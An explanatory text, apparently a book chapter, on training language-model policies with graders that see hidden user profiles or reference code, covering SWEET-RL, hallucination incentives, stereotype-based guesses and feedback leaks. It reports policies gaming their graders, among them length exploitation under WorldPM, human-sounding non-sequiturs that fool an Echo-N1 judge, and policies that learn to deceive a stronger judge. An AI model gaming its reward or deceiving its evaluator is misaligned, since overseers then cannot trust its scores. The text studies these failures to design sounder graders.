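### When the critic ranks the policy's messages

A critic can also judge the policy's possible next messages directly. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, uses this approach. It introduces ColBench, a set of tasks in which the policy has to find out what a collaborator wants before it writes a program or designs a web page.

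In the programming tasks, the policy gets a short description of a Python function but not the details. A larger language model plays a collaborator who sees the reference code. The collaborator answers questions briefly in ordinary language and isn't allowed to write code. After at most ten rounds, the policy submits its function and receives a reward of 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

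Training has two stages and uses 15,000 conversations recorded in advance. In the first stage, the researchers take pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other, and train an advantage model to tell which is which. This model has the reference code in its prompt and gives each of the policy's messages a score A. The chance that it assigns to the better conversation being better is

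1 / (1 + e^−β(ΣA⁺ − ΣA⁻))

where ΣA⁺ and ΣA⁻ add up the message scores in the better and the worse conversation. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to whole conversations, and β is a scaling constant. If the collaborator's replies are predictable, the true advantages in a conversation add up to its reward minus the reward expected at the start. Both conversations start from the same task, so the starting value cancels, and labels for whole conversations can teach the model about single messages.

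The score A is itself the average, over the tokens in a message, of how much more likely the trained model finds each token than its original version did:

A = (1/L) · Σ_l log[ π_θ(token l) / π_ref(token l) ]

Here L is the number of tokens, π_θ is the trained advantage model and π_ref is the original. Without the division by L, the policy learned to write shorter and shorter messages, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

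In the second stage, the policy writes 16 possible messages for each turn, seeing only the conversation so far. The advantage model, which can see the reference code, scores them. The program picks one message at random from the better half and one from the worse half. It then trains the policy to prefer the first, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The collaborator takes no part in this stage.

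The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did on 1,000 new programming tasks.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Removing the reference code from the advantage model's input lowered the policy's success rate by 9.2 percentage points. The policy then did worse than one trained with ordinary DPO on whole conversations, which needs no advantage model. Scoring each message separately therefore helped only when the scorer had the reference code, which showed what the collaborator wanted. The full method solved 40.4% of tasks, the same as GPT-4o, but with only 3,000 training conversations it did worse than ordinary DPO.

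One of the printed conversations shows that a policy can ask the right question and still fail because of the simulated collaborator. The task was to write a function that checks whether a tribe qualifies for government recognition, and the reference code required an ancestry ratio of at least 25%. The trained policy asked about the ratio repeatedly, but the collaborator said it wasn't sure of the figure, and the final function left out the threshold. In another conversation about the same task, the collaborator gave the figure to an untrained model.

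The baseline argument doesn't cover SWEET-RL, because its advantage model scores the policy's actions and so determines which messages become more likely. That makes it a reward model with hidden context. Zhou and colleagues prove that in an ordinary policy gradient, the informed advantages would average out to the correct values across the reference programs that are possible given the conversation. But SWEET-RL trains the policy with DPO, which uses only the ranking of two messages, so this proof doesn't cover it either.

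Many small gains can therefore outweigh a few large losses, as they can in a reward model trained on comparisons. Suppose a description doesn't say what the function should do with an empty list, and the reference code usually returns 0. An advantage model that is given the code may usually rank assuming 0 above asking, because assuming saves a round. DPO would then teach the policy to assume 0, even if a wrong assumption is far worse than an extra round.

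Zhou and colleagues don't report how often such cases occurred. ColBench doesn't penalize questions as long as the policy stays within ten rounds, which makes the problem less likely there. In the tribe example, the trained policy also asked questions for longer than the untrained one before it wrote its code.

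## Risks when the grader knows more than the policy

A grader that sees the applicant's deadline can judge whether a reply suits the applicant, but not whether the information available to the policy supported that reply. A reply that fits by luck can therefore score as well as one that fits because the policy asked about the deadline, and a sensible reply can score as badly as a careless one. Researchers have measured some of these problems, mostly in experiments that were not designed to test hidden context, and have only argued for others.

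### Lucky guesses

Suppose the policy makes a light edit and adds, "Since you need to send this today, I've kept the changes small," though the user never mentioned a deadline. The remark is true for 70% of users, and a grader that sees the user's profile may reward it as attentive. If the remark gains 0.1 points when true and loses 0.1 when false, it raises the average score by 0.7 · 0.1 − 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.04, so training makes it more common. The policy then tells 30% of users something false about themselves. Training would discourage the remark only if the penalty were more than about 2.3 times the bonus.

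John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the general problem in a 2023 talk. One of his examples, reported by The Decoder, is a training question that asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. Copying the correct answer teaches the model to state what it has learned if it has already learned the title, but to make up titles if it hasn't. The people who write the answers can't tell which case applies, because they can't see what the model has learned.

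The imitation gap is a version of the same problem. The essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* adds that developers get no warning when a model fills in missing facts with confident guesses.

Schulman's remedy for made-up answers was reinforcement learning. Goldberg (2023), who restated the argument in writing, explains that such answers are usually wrong and score badly in the long run, so the policy learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

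This works less well for facts about a user. A made-up film title is almost always wrong, but a guess that the applicant is in a hurry is right 70% of the time. Low scores for wrong guesses will discourage such guessing only if they are low enough, as an earlier chapter showed with the guessing threshold. Goldberg suggests very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for wrong answers, but warns that this is hard to get right. Schulman saw another obstacle with reward models trained on rankings, because rankings don't record how much better one answer is than another.

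Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary tests encourage the same habit. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. They want to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored, because adding separate tests for made-up answers would leave the old incentive in place. Giving the grader an answer key doesn't solve this problem, because the grader will still mark a lucky guess as correct and, unless its instructions say otherwise, may give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

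Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models invent details about users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as a job, a climbing trip and a cat. The models wrote six personalized texts for each person, including a gift suggestion and a description of the person's home. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 143,616 claims from these texts and counted a claim as unsupported if it rested on a stereotype or on nothing.

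Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were unsupported. The rate was 27.0% for gift suggestions and 57.8% for descriptions of the home. Ordinary requests would probably produce lower rates, because the prompt told the models to be specific and personalized, and nobody can describe an unseen home without inventing something. When the researchers directly asked the models what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The models seem able to recognise what the facts support, but they go beyond it when a task encourages them to invent details.

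The study tested finished models and did not compare training methods. It therefore shows that models already have a tendency that a badly designed grader could reward, but not that hidden context makes this tendency worse.

Its judge also demonstrates a remedy. The judge had each person's full profile of 15 attributes but was told to decide whether a claim was supported using only the three facts the model had seen. A lucky guess counted as unsupported even if the profile confirmed it. The judge used the profile only to check claims for accuracy.

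A training grader could work the same way. It would use the profile to score how well the answer serves the user, then deduct points for every claim about the user that the visible conversation doesn't support, even if the claim is true. The remark about sending the letter today would lose points every time. The answer could still say "If you need to send this today, these small fixes are enough" or ask about the deadline without losing points.

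Penalizing irrelevant personal details is not enough to prevent guessing. The grading rubric in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives −3 to −5 points to answers crammed with such details. But the remark about the deadline is highly relevant, so an answer that includes it could still score well. The rubric also gives −1 to an answer that should have used personal information and didn't. If the policy has never seen that information, this deduction encourages it to guess.

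The policy should not check its own claims. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 48.7% that way. Across the 12 models, those that classified the smallest share of their claims as unsupported tended to have the largest share by the judge's count, although 12 models are too few to be sure of the trend.

Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can also teach it to deny things it knows. kalomaze's *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* describes a small experiment that trained Qwen3-8B to doubt questions about invented researchers and answer questions about real ones. The first attempt used an uneven mix of the two kinds of question and a reward with no upper limit, and the model increasingly denied knowing real people. Balancing the mix and rewarding typical scores instead of ever higher ones avoided this. This is one blogger's result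 with one small model, but it suggests that developers should include users whose preferences are clear from the conversation. Otherwise, a policy that always hedges or asks could score just as well.

Developers can also test directly whether a policy pretends to know a user. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that refer to false memories, with openings such as "Do you remember...", to check whether the assistant pretends to remember.

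### Marks lost on facts nobody mentioned

A reasonable reply can also score badly through bad luck. For example, the policy makes a sensible light edit but scores 0 because the user turns out to have three weeks. Such low scores are useful, even if they seem unfair, as long as the profiles occur in realistic proportions and training averages the scores.

Hidden profiles become harmful if they include unusual users too often. A developer who writes profiles may prefer facts that change the best answer, since other facts hardly affect the score, and so include too many of these users. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2% of real employers reject letters longer than 200 words, but 20% of the training profiles include this rule. A reply that ignores the rule scores 1 if the employer has no limit and −3 if there is one, while asking first always scores 0.9. Ignoring the rule then averages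 0.92 with real employers but 0.2 in training, so training favors asking first even though it scores slightly worse with real employers.

| Employers with a limit | Average score without asking | Average score for asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in real life | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 20%, as in training | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The policy learns to ask everyone about a word limit, although real users would be slightly better off without the question.

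Low marks for bad luck also cause trouble if the developer treats each score as a final verdict on the answer. Suppose the policy writes light edits and rewrites equally often, and the developer trains it to imitate only the answers that scored 1, where it happened to guess correctly. Those answers are 70% light edits and 30% rewrites, the same mixture that an informed teacher produces. A policy that copies this mixture does worse than one that always makes the light edit, which has the higher average score.

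One remedy is to drop cases where the policy could not have discovered the hidden fact. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersEvalBench*, a test of graders. Each scenario contains earlier conversations with a user and a new request. For example, a user who once wanted only online options later prefers a mix of online and in-person, and the answer should follow the newer preference. Before the conversations were generated, a model checked whether the planned history would show which preference applied. The researchers revised plans that failed and discarded those that failed again. After this and further quality checks, 403 of 456 scenarios remained.

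For training, the check should include what the policy could have learned by asking. If the developer dropped every case where the letter didn't reveal the deadline, the policy would lose the examples that teach it to ask.

Another remedy is to have the grader consider what a well-informed assistant could have inferred from the visible conversation. The same benchmark suggests that this is difficult for graders. They had to judge whether an answer used what the user had said appropriately, too little or too much. On a subset that people also judged, people recognized 94.4% of the answers that used it too little, while the best model recognized 63.9%. Highlighting the relevant messages helped only slightly, so the main difficulty was probably deciding how the information should affect the answer, rather than finding it. Two people who judged the same 200 answers agreed 83.5% of the time, so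 some cases are unclear to people too.

Graders may do better with narrower questions. In Sun and colleagues' study, the judge and a human annotator agreed on whether the three facts supported a claim in 95% of 400 cases. Comparing one claim with three short facts is easier than working out what a long history implies. A developer could therefore ask the grader to quote the message that supports each claim, rather than give a general verdict on what the policy should have known.

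However, if the grader scores an answer only by what the policy could have inferred, it again has to estimate how many applicants are in a hurry, which the hidden profile was meant to avoid. It therefore seems better to keep using the profile to score usefulness, and to check claims about the user against what the policy could have inferred. Developers could also limit the penalty for missing a fact that no question would have revealed. Limiting it in other cases would encourage guessing again.

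### Cues that stand in for a person

A policy that can't see the profile learns to rely on anything in the prompt that predicts it. For example, if letters with grammar mistakes usually come with the profile of an inexperienced applicant who wants simple wording, the policy learns to simplify such letters, including one from a senior engineer writing in a third language.

Training can exaggerate the pattern. If 60% of these profiles want simple wording, always simplifying scores best, so the policy learns to simplify for every user. The 60% figure may also be inaccurate, since language models often write the profiles and may base them on stereotypes.

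Sun and colleagues found some evidence that models rely on stereotypes when they have little information about a person. A third of their invented people fit common expectations, a third defied them, and a third did neither. One of those who defied expectations was a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. The table shows the share of unsupported claims.

| People described | Based on a stereotype | Based on nothing | Total |
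|---|---|---|---|
| Fit common expectations | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neither fit nor defy them | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Defy common expectations | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about people who defied expectations than about people who fit them. The rates for the first two groups were almost the same, which suggests that models use stereotypes by default and do so less when the facts are unusual. The experiment didn't train any models, so it doesn't show whether training with hidden profiles strengthens this tendency.

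The profile can also contain stereotypes. In a pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had models keep a memory of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes and removed only 0.4% per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The researchers had told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so some of the growth came from the instructions.

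A developer might give the grader a model-written memory as a user profile. If the memory contains unsupported assumptions, a policy that makes the same assumptions would score well for repeating them, and no correct answer key exists to reveal the mistake. Sun and colleagues recommend recording whether each detail was stated by the user, inferred by a model from evidence, or unsupported. Developers could then leave the unsupported details out of the grader's prompt.

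Developers can also balance the training profiles so that grammar mistakes, names and other signs of a person's background don't predict preferences. But perfect balance would also remove useful clues, such as a closing date in a letter, which suggests that the applicant is in a hurry. Developers have to decide which clues concern the task and which concern the kind of person who might be asking.

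A developer can test for assumptions about a letter's author by changing one cue and leaving everything else the same. For example, they could add grammar mistakes to half of a set of letters and count how often the policy switches to simpler wording when the user hasn't asked for it. A penalty for unsupported claims would miss these assumptions, because the policy can simplify a letter without saying anything about its author.

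### Hidden facts that reach the policy

The policy can learn what a profile calls for even when its prompt leaves the profile out. If training pairs the same letter with the same profile hundreds of times, the policy can memorise that this letter needs a light edit. The solution is to draw a new profile that is plausible for the prompt each time the prompt is reused.

The expected reward helps detect this kind of leak. In the running example, a policy that neither asks a question nor finds a clue in the letter can average at most 0.7. If the training score reaches 0.85, the policy must be getting information about the deadline. The developer can then test the policy on new letters. If the score drops to 0.7, the policy has memorised the training examples. If it stays at 0.85, the letters contain clues to the deadline, and the developer should check whether real letters contain the same clues.

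Written feedback leaks the hidden context more directly. Suppose a grader writes, "The user had to send this today, so the rewrite was useless", and the policy reads this before it tries again. The second reply will be better, but only because the feedback revealed the deadline. The comment "You didn't ask how much time the user had" would teach the policy something it can use with the next person. Before passing on feedback, a developer can have another model try to guess the hidden facts from it, then rewrite any comment that makes them easy to guess.

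Copying an informed teacher can have a similar effect. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the student increasingly referred to reference solutions that it had never received. A likely explanation is that the teacher, which had a solution in its prompt, favoured words that referred to it, and training moved the student towards those words without teaching it what the solution contained.

Simulated users can also reveal too much. If a simulated applicant opens with "It's due today, so small fixes only, please", the policy never has to ask about the deadline. It may then fail to ask real applicants, who often say less. To measure how much the simulated users reveal, a developer can have a separate model guess the deadline after each message. Before the policy asks, the guesses should be right about 70% of the time, the same as always guessing "today". They should improve once the user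 has answered a question about the deadline.

Another risk is that a simulated user that is given the scoring criteria can steer the conversation towards a good score. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of emotional support in which the model playing the user is given its situation but not the scoring criteria. However, a second model sees the running scores and can instruct the first to become more defensive, so some information about the scores still reaches the simulated user. Withholding the criteria is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't stop the simulated user from volunteering its own goal.

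The policy can also learn to extract hidden facts with intrusive questions. Suppose the grader deducts 0.1 for every question because questions take time. "When do you need to send this?" and "Are you out of work?" then get the same deduction. If unemployed applicants are usually in a hurry, both questions help predict the deadline. A simulated user may answer the second politely, while a real person might be offended and leave.

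This risk is mostly theoretical, though SOTOPIA-RL reports a related problem. Its reward didn't cover keeping secrets, and the trained agents kept them less well. Developers could deduct more for sensitive questions and have some simulated users refuse to answer or end the conversation. They could also remove anything from the profile that the task doesn't require. If the grader has no information about the applicant's health or finances, questions about them are less likely to raise the score.

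### Vague answers and a grader that knows the goal

A grader that is told what the user wants may read too much into a vague answer. Suppose the policy makes a few minor changes to a letter and writes, "I've adjusted the letter to suit your situation." If the grader is told that the letter must go out today, it may conclude that the policy deliberately kept the edit small, but if it is told that the user has weeks, it may treat the same changes as the start of a thorough revision.

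If this happens, training could reward vague answers. In the invented example below, the careful grader scores only what the vague answer contains, while the generous grader uses the profile to fill in what the answer leaves out.

| Answer and grader | Must send today (70%) | Has weeks (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit, either grader | 9 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Vague answer, careful grader | 4 | 4 | 4 |
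| Vague answer, generous grader | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the generous grader, the vague answer beats the light edit even though it helps nobody much.

This is still a hypothesis, and the available evidence is only indirect. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the true profile may have influenced their judge's borderline decisions, although they had instructed it to use the profile only for a separate accuracy check. The human annotator, who never saw the profile, agreed with the judge on 95% of claims, so the profile probably had little influence on which claims the judge counted as supported. But the judge was checking specific claims, and a grader that scores general helpfulness has more room for interpretation.

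On the statute questions from an earlier chapter, however, a judge with the official answers was more often too strict than too lenient. An answer key may make a grader strict because it lists what the answer should contain. A user's goal contains no such list, so the result may not apply to a grader that sees the goal instead.

A direct test would need three answers to each request, two written for different user profiles and a third that is deliberately vague. The grader would score all three under both profiles. If the vague answer scored high under both, the grader might be using the profiles to fill gaps in it, but the answer might also be a good compromise that suits both users. To distinguish these cases, people who haven't seen either profile would list the concrete changes that each answer makes, and a second grader would score the lists against the profiles. If the vague answer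 scored much lower as a list than in full, the first grader was probably filling gaps.

The same procedure could be a remedy. One model, without seeing the profile, would list what the answer does, and another would judge whether those actions serve the user. A version that uses less compute would have a single grader quote the part of the answer that meets each of the user's needs before giving a score.

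### Accurate graders that train badly

Developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of answers before they use it in training. A mistake that barely affects the test score can matter much more during training. Suppose a grader overrates an odd phrase that appears in 1 of every 1,000 test answers. This lowers its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the policy produces the phrase during training and is rewarded for it, it may start to use the phrase in every answer.

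In *Echo-N1*, for example, Zhang and colleagues were training a companion chatbot and wanted its messages to sound as if a person had written them. They trained two judges to tell human messages from machine-written ones. One judge saw only the message, and the other also saw the conversation before it.

| Judge | Accuracy on the main test | Accuracy on outputs that had fooled another judge |
|---|---|---|
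| Sees only the message | 90.83% | 90.6% |
| Also sees the conversation | 89.45% | 31.3% |

The outputs in the last column came from an earlier training run, in which the policy had learned to fool a general-purpose judge model. The judge that saw only the message did better on both tests. When the researchers used it in training, however, the policy learned to write natural-sounding messages that did not follow logically from the conversation. For example, "Haha, long day, how about you?" sounds human but makes no sense as a reply to a question about train times. The judge could not detect this because it was not given the question. Zhang and colleagues concluded that only the judge that saw the conversation was suitable for training.

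The conversation was not hidden context, because the policy saw it too. The judge that failed knew less than the policy, so the experiment supports giving a grader at least as much information as the policy has. It doesn't show whether giving the grader more is safe. Testing a grader on past failures also has limits, since the new policy exploited a weakness that those failures did not reveal.

Another experiment in *Echo-N1* did involve hidden context. The researchers trained a reward model called WorldPM to judge empathy, and it chose the better answer in 98.00% of test pairs. Their own judge, which writes out its reasoning, scored 93.30% under a stricter rule that required a correct choice with the answers in both orders. When WorldPM was used to train a policy, it rewarded longer answers, and the policy's answers grew until they reached the maximum length. WorldPM had learned to rely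 too much on length because the preferred answers in its training data were usually longer. Policies trained with the researchers' own judge improved more steadily.

WorldPM compared each answer with a good reference answer that the policy couldn't see. This didn't correct WorldPM's preference for long answers. The policy still learned to exploit that preference, but this began after about 4,000 training samples, instead of 3,000 without the reference.

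Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar gap between how judges perform in tests and in training. They trained smaller judges to agree with a stronger one, then used them to train policies. Judges that didn't reason before scoring agreed well with the stronger judge on fixed answers, but policies learned to exploit them. Giving such a judge detailed marking criteria that the policy couldn't see improved its agreement with the stronger judge but didn't prevent the exploitation. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high scores from the stronger judge, but some did so by learning to deceive it.

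Checking a weaker grader with a stronger model is therefore not enough, because one trick may fool both. Developers need to test the grader on answers from the policy it is training, and repeat the test as the policy changes. They should also have people read some of the highest-scoring answers, where the policy's tricks are most likely to appear. For the cover letter, applicants with known deadlines could rate replies from several stages of a short trial run. If their ratings fall while the grader's scores keep rising, the developer should stop the run and fix the grader before training further.
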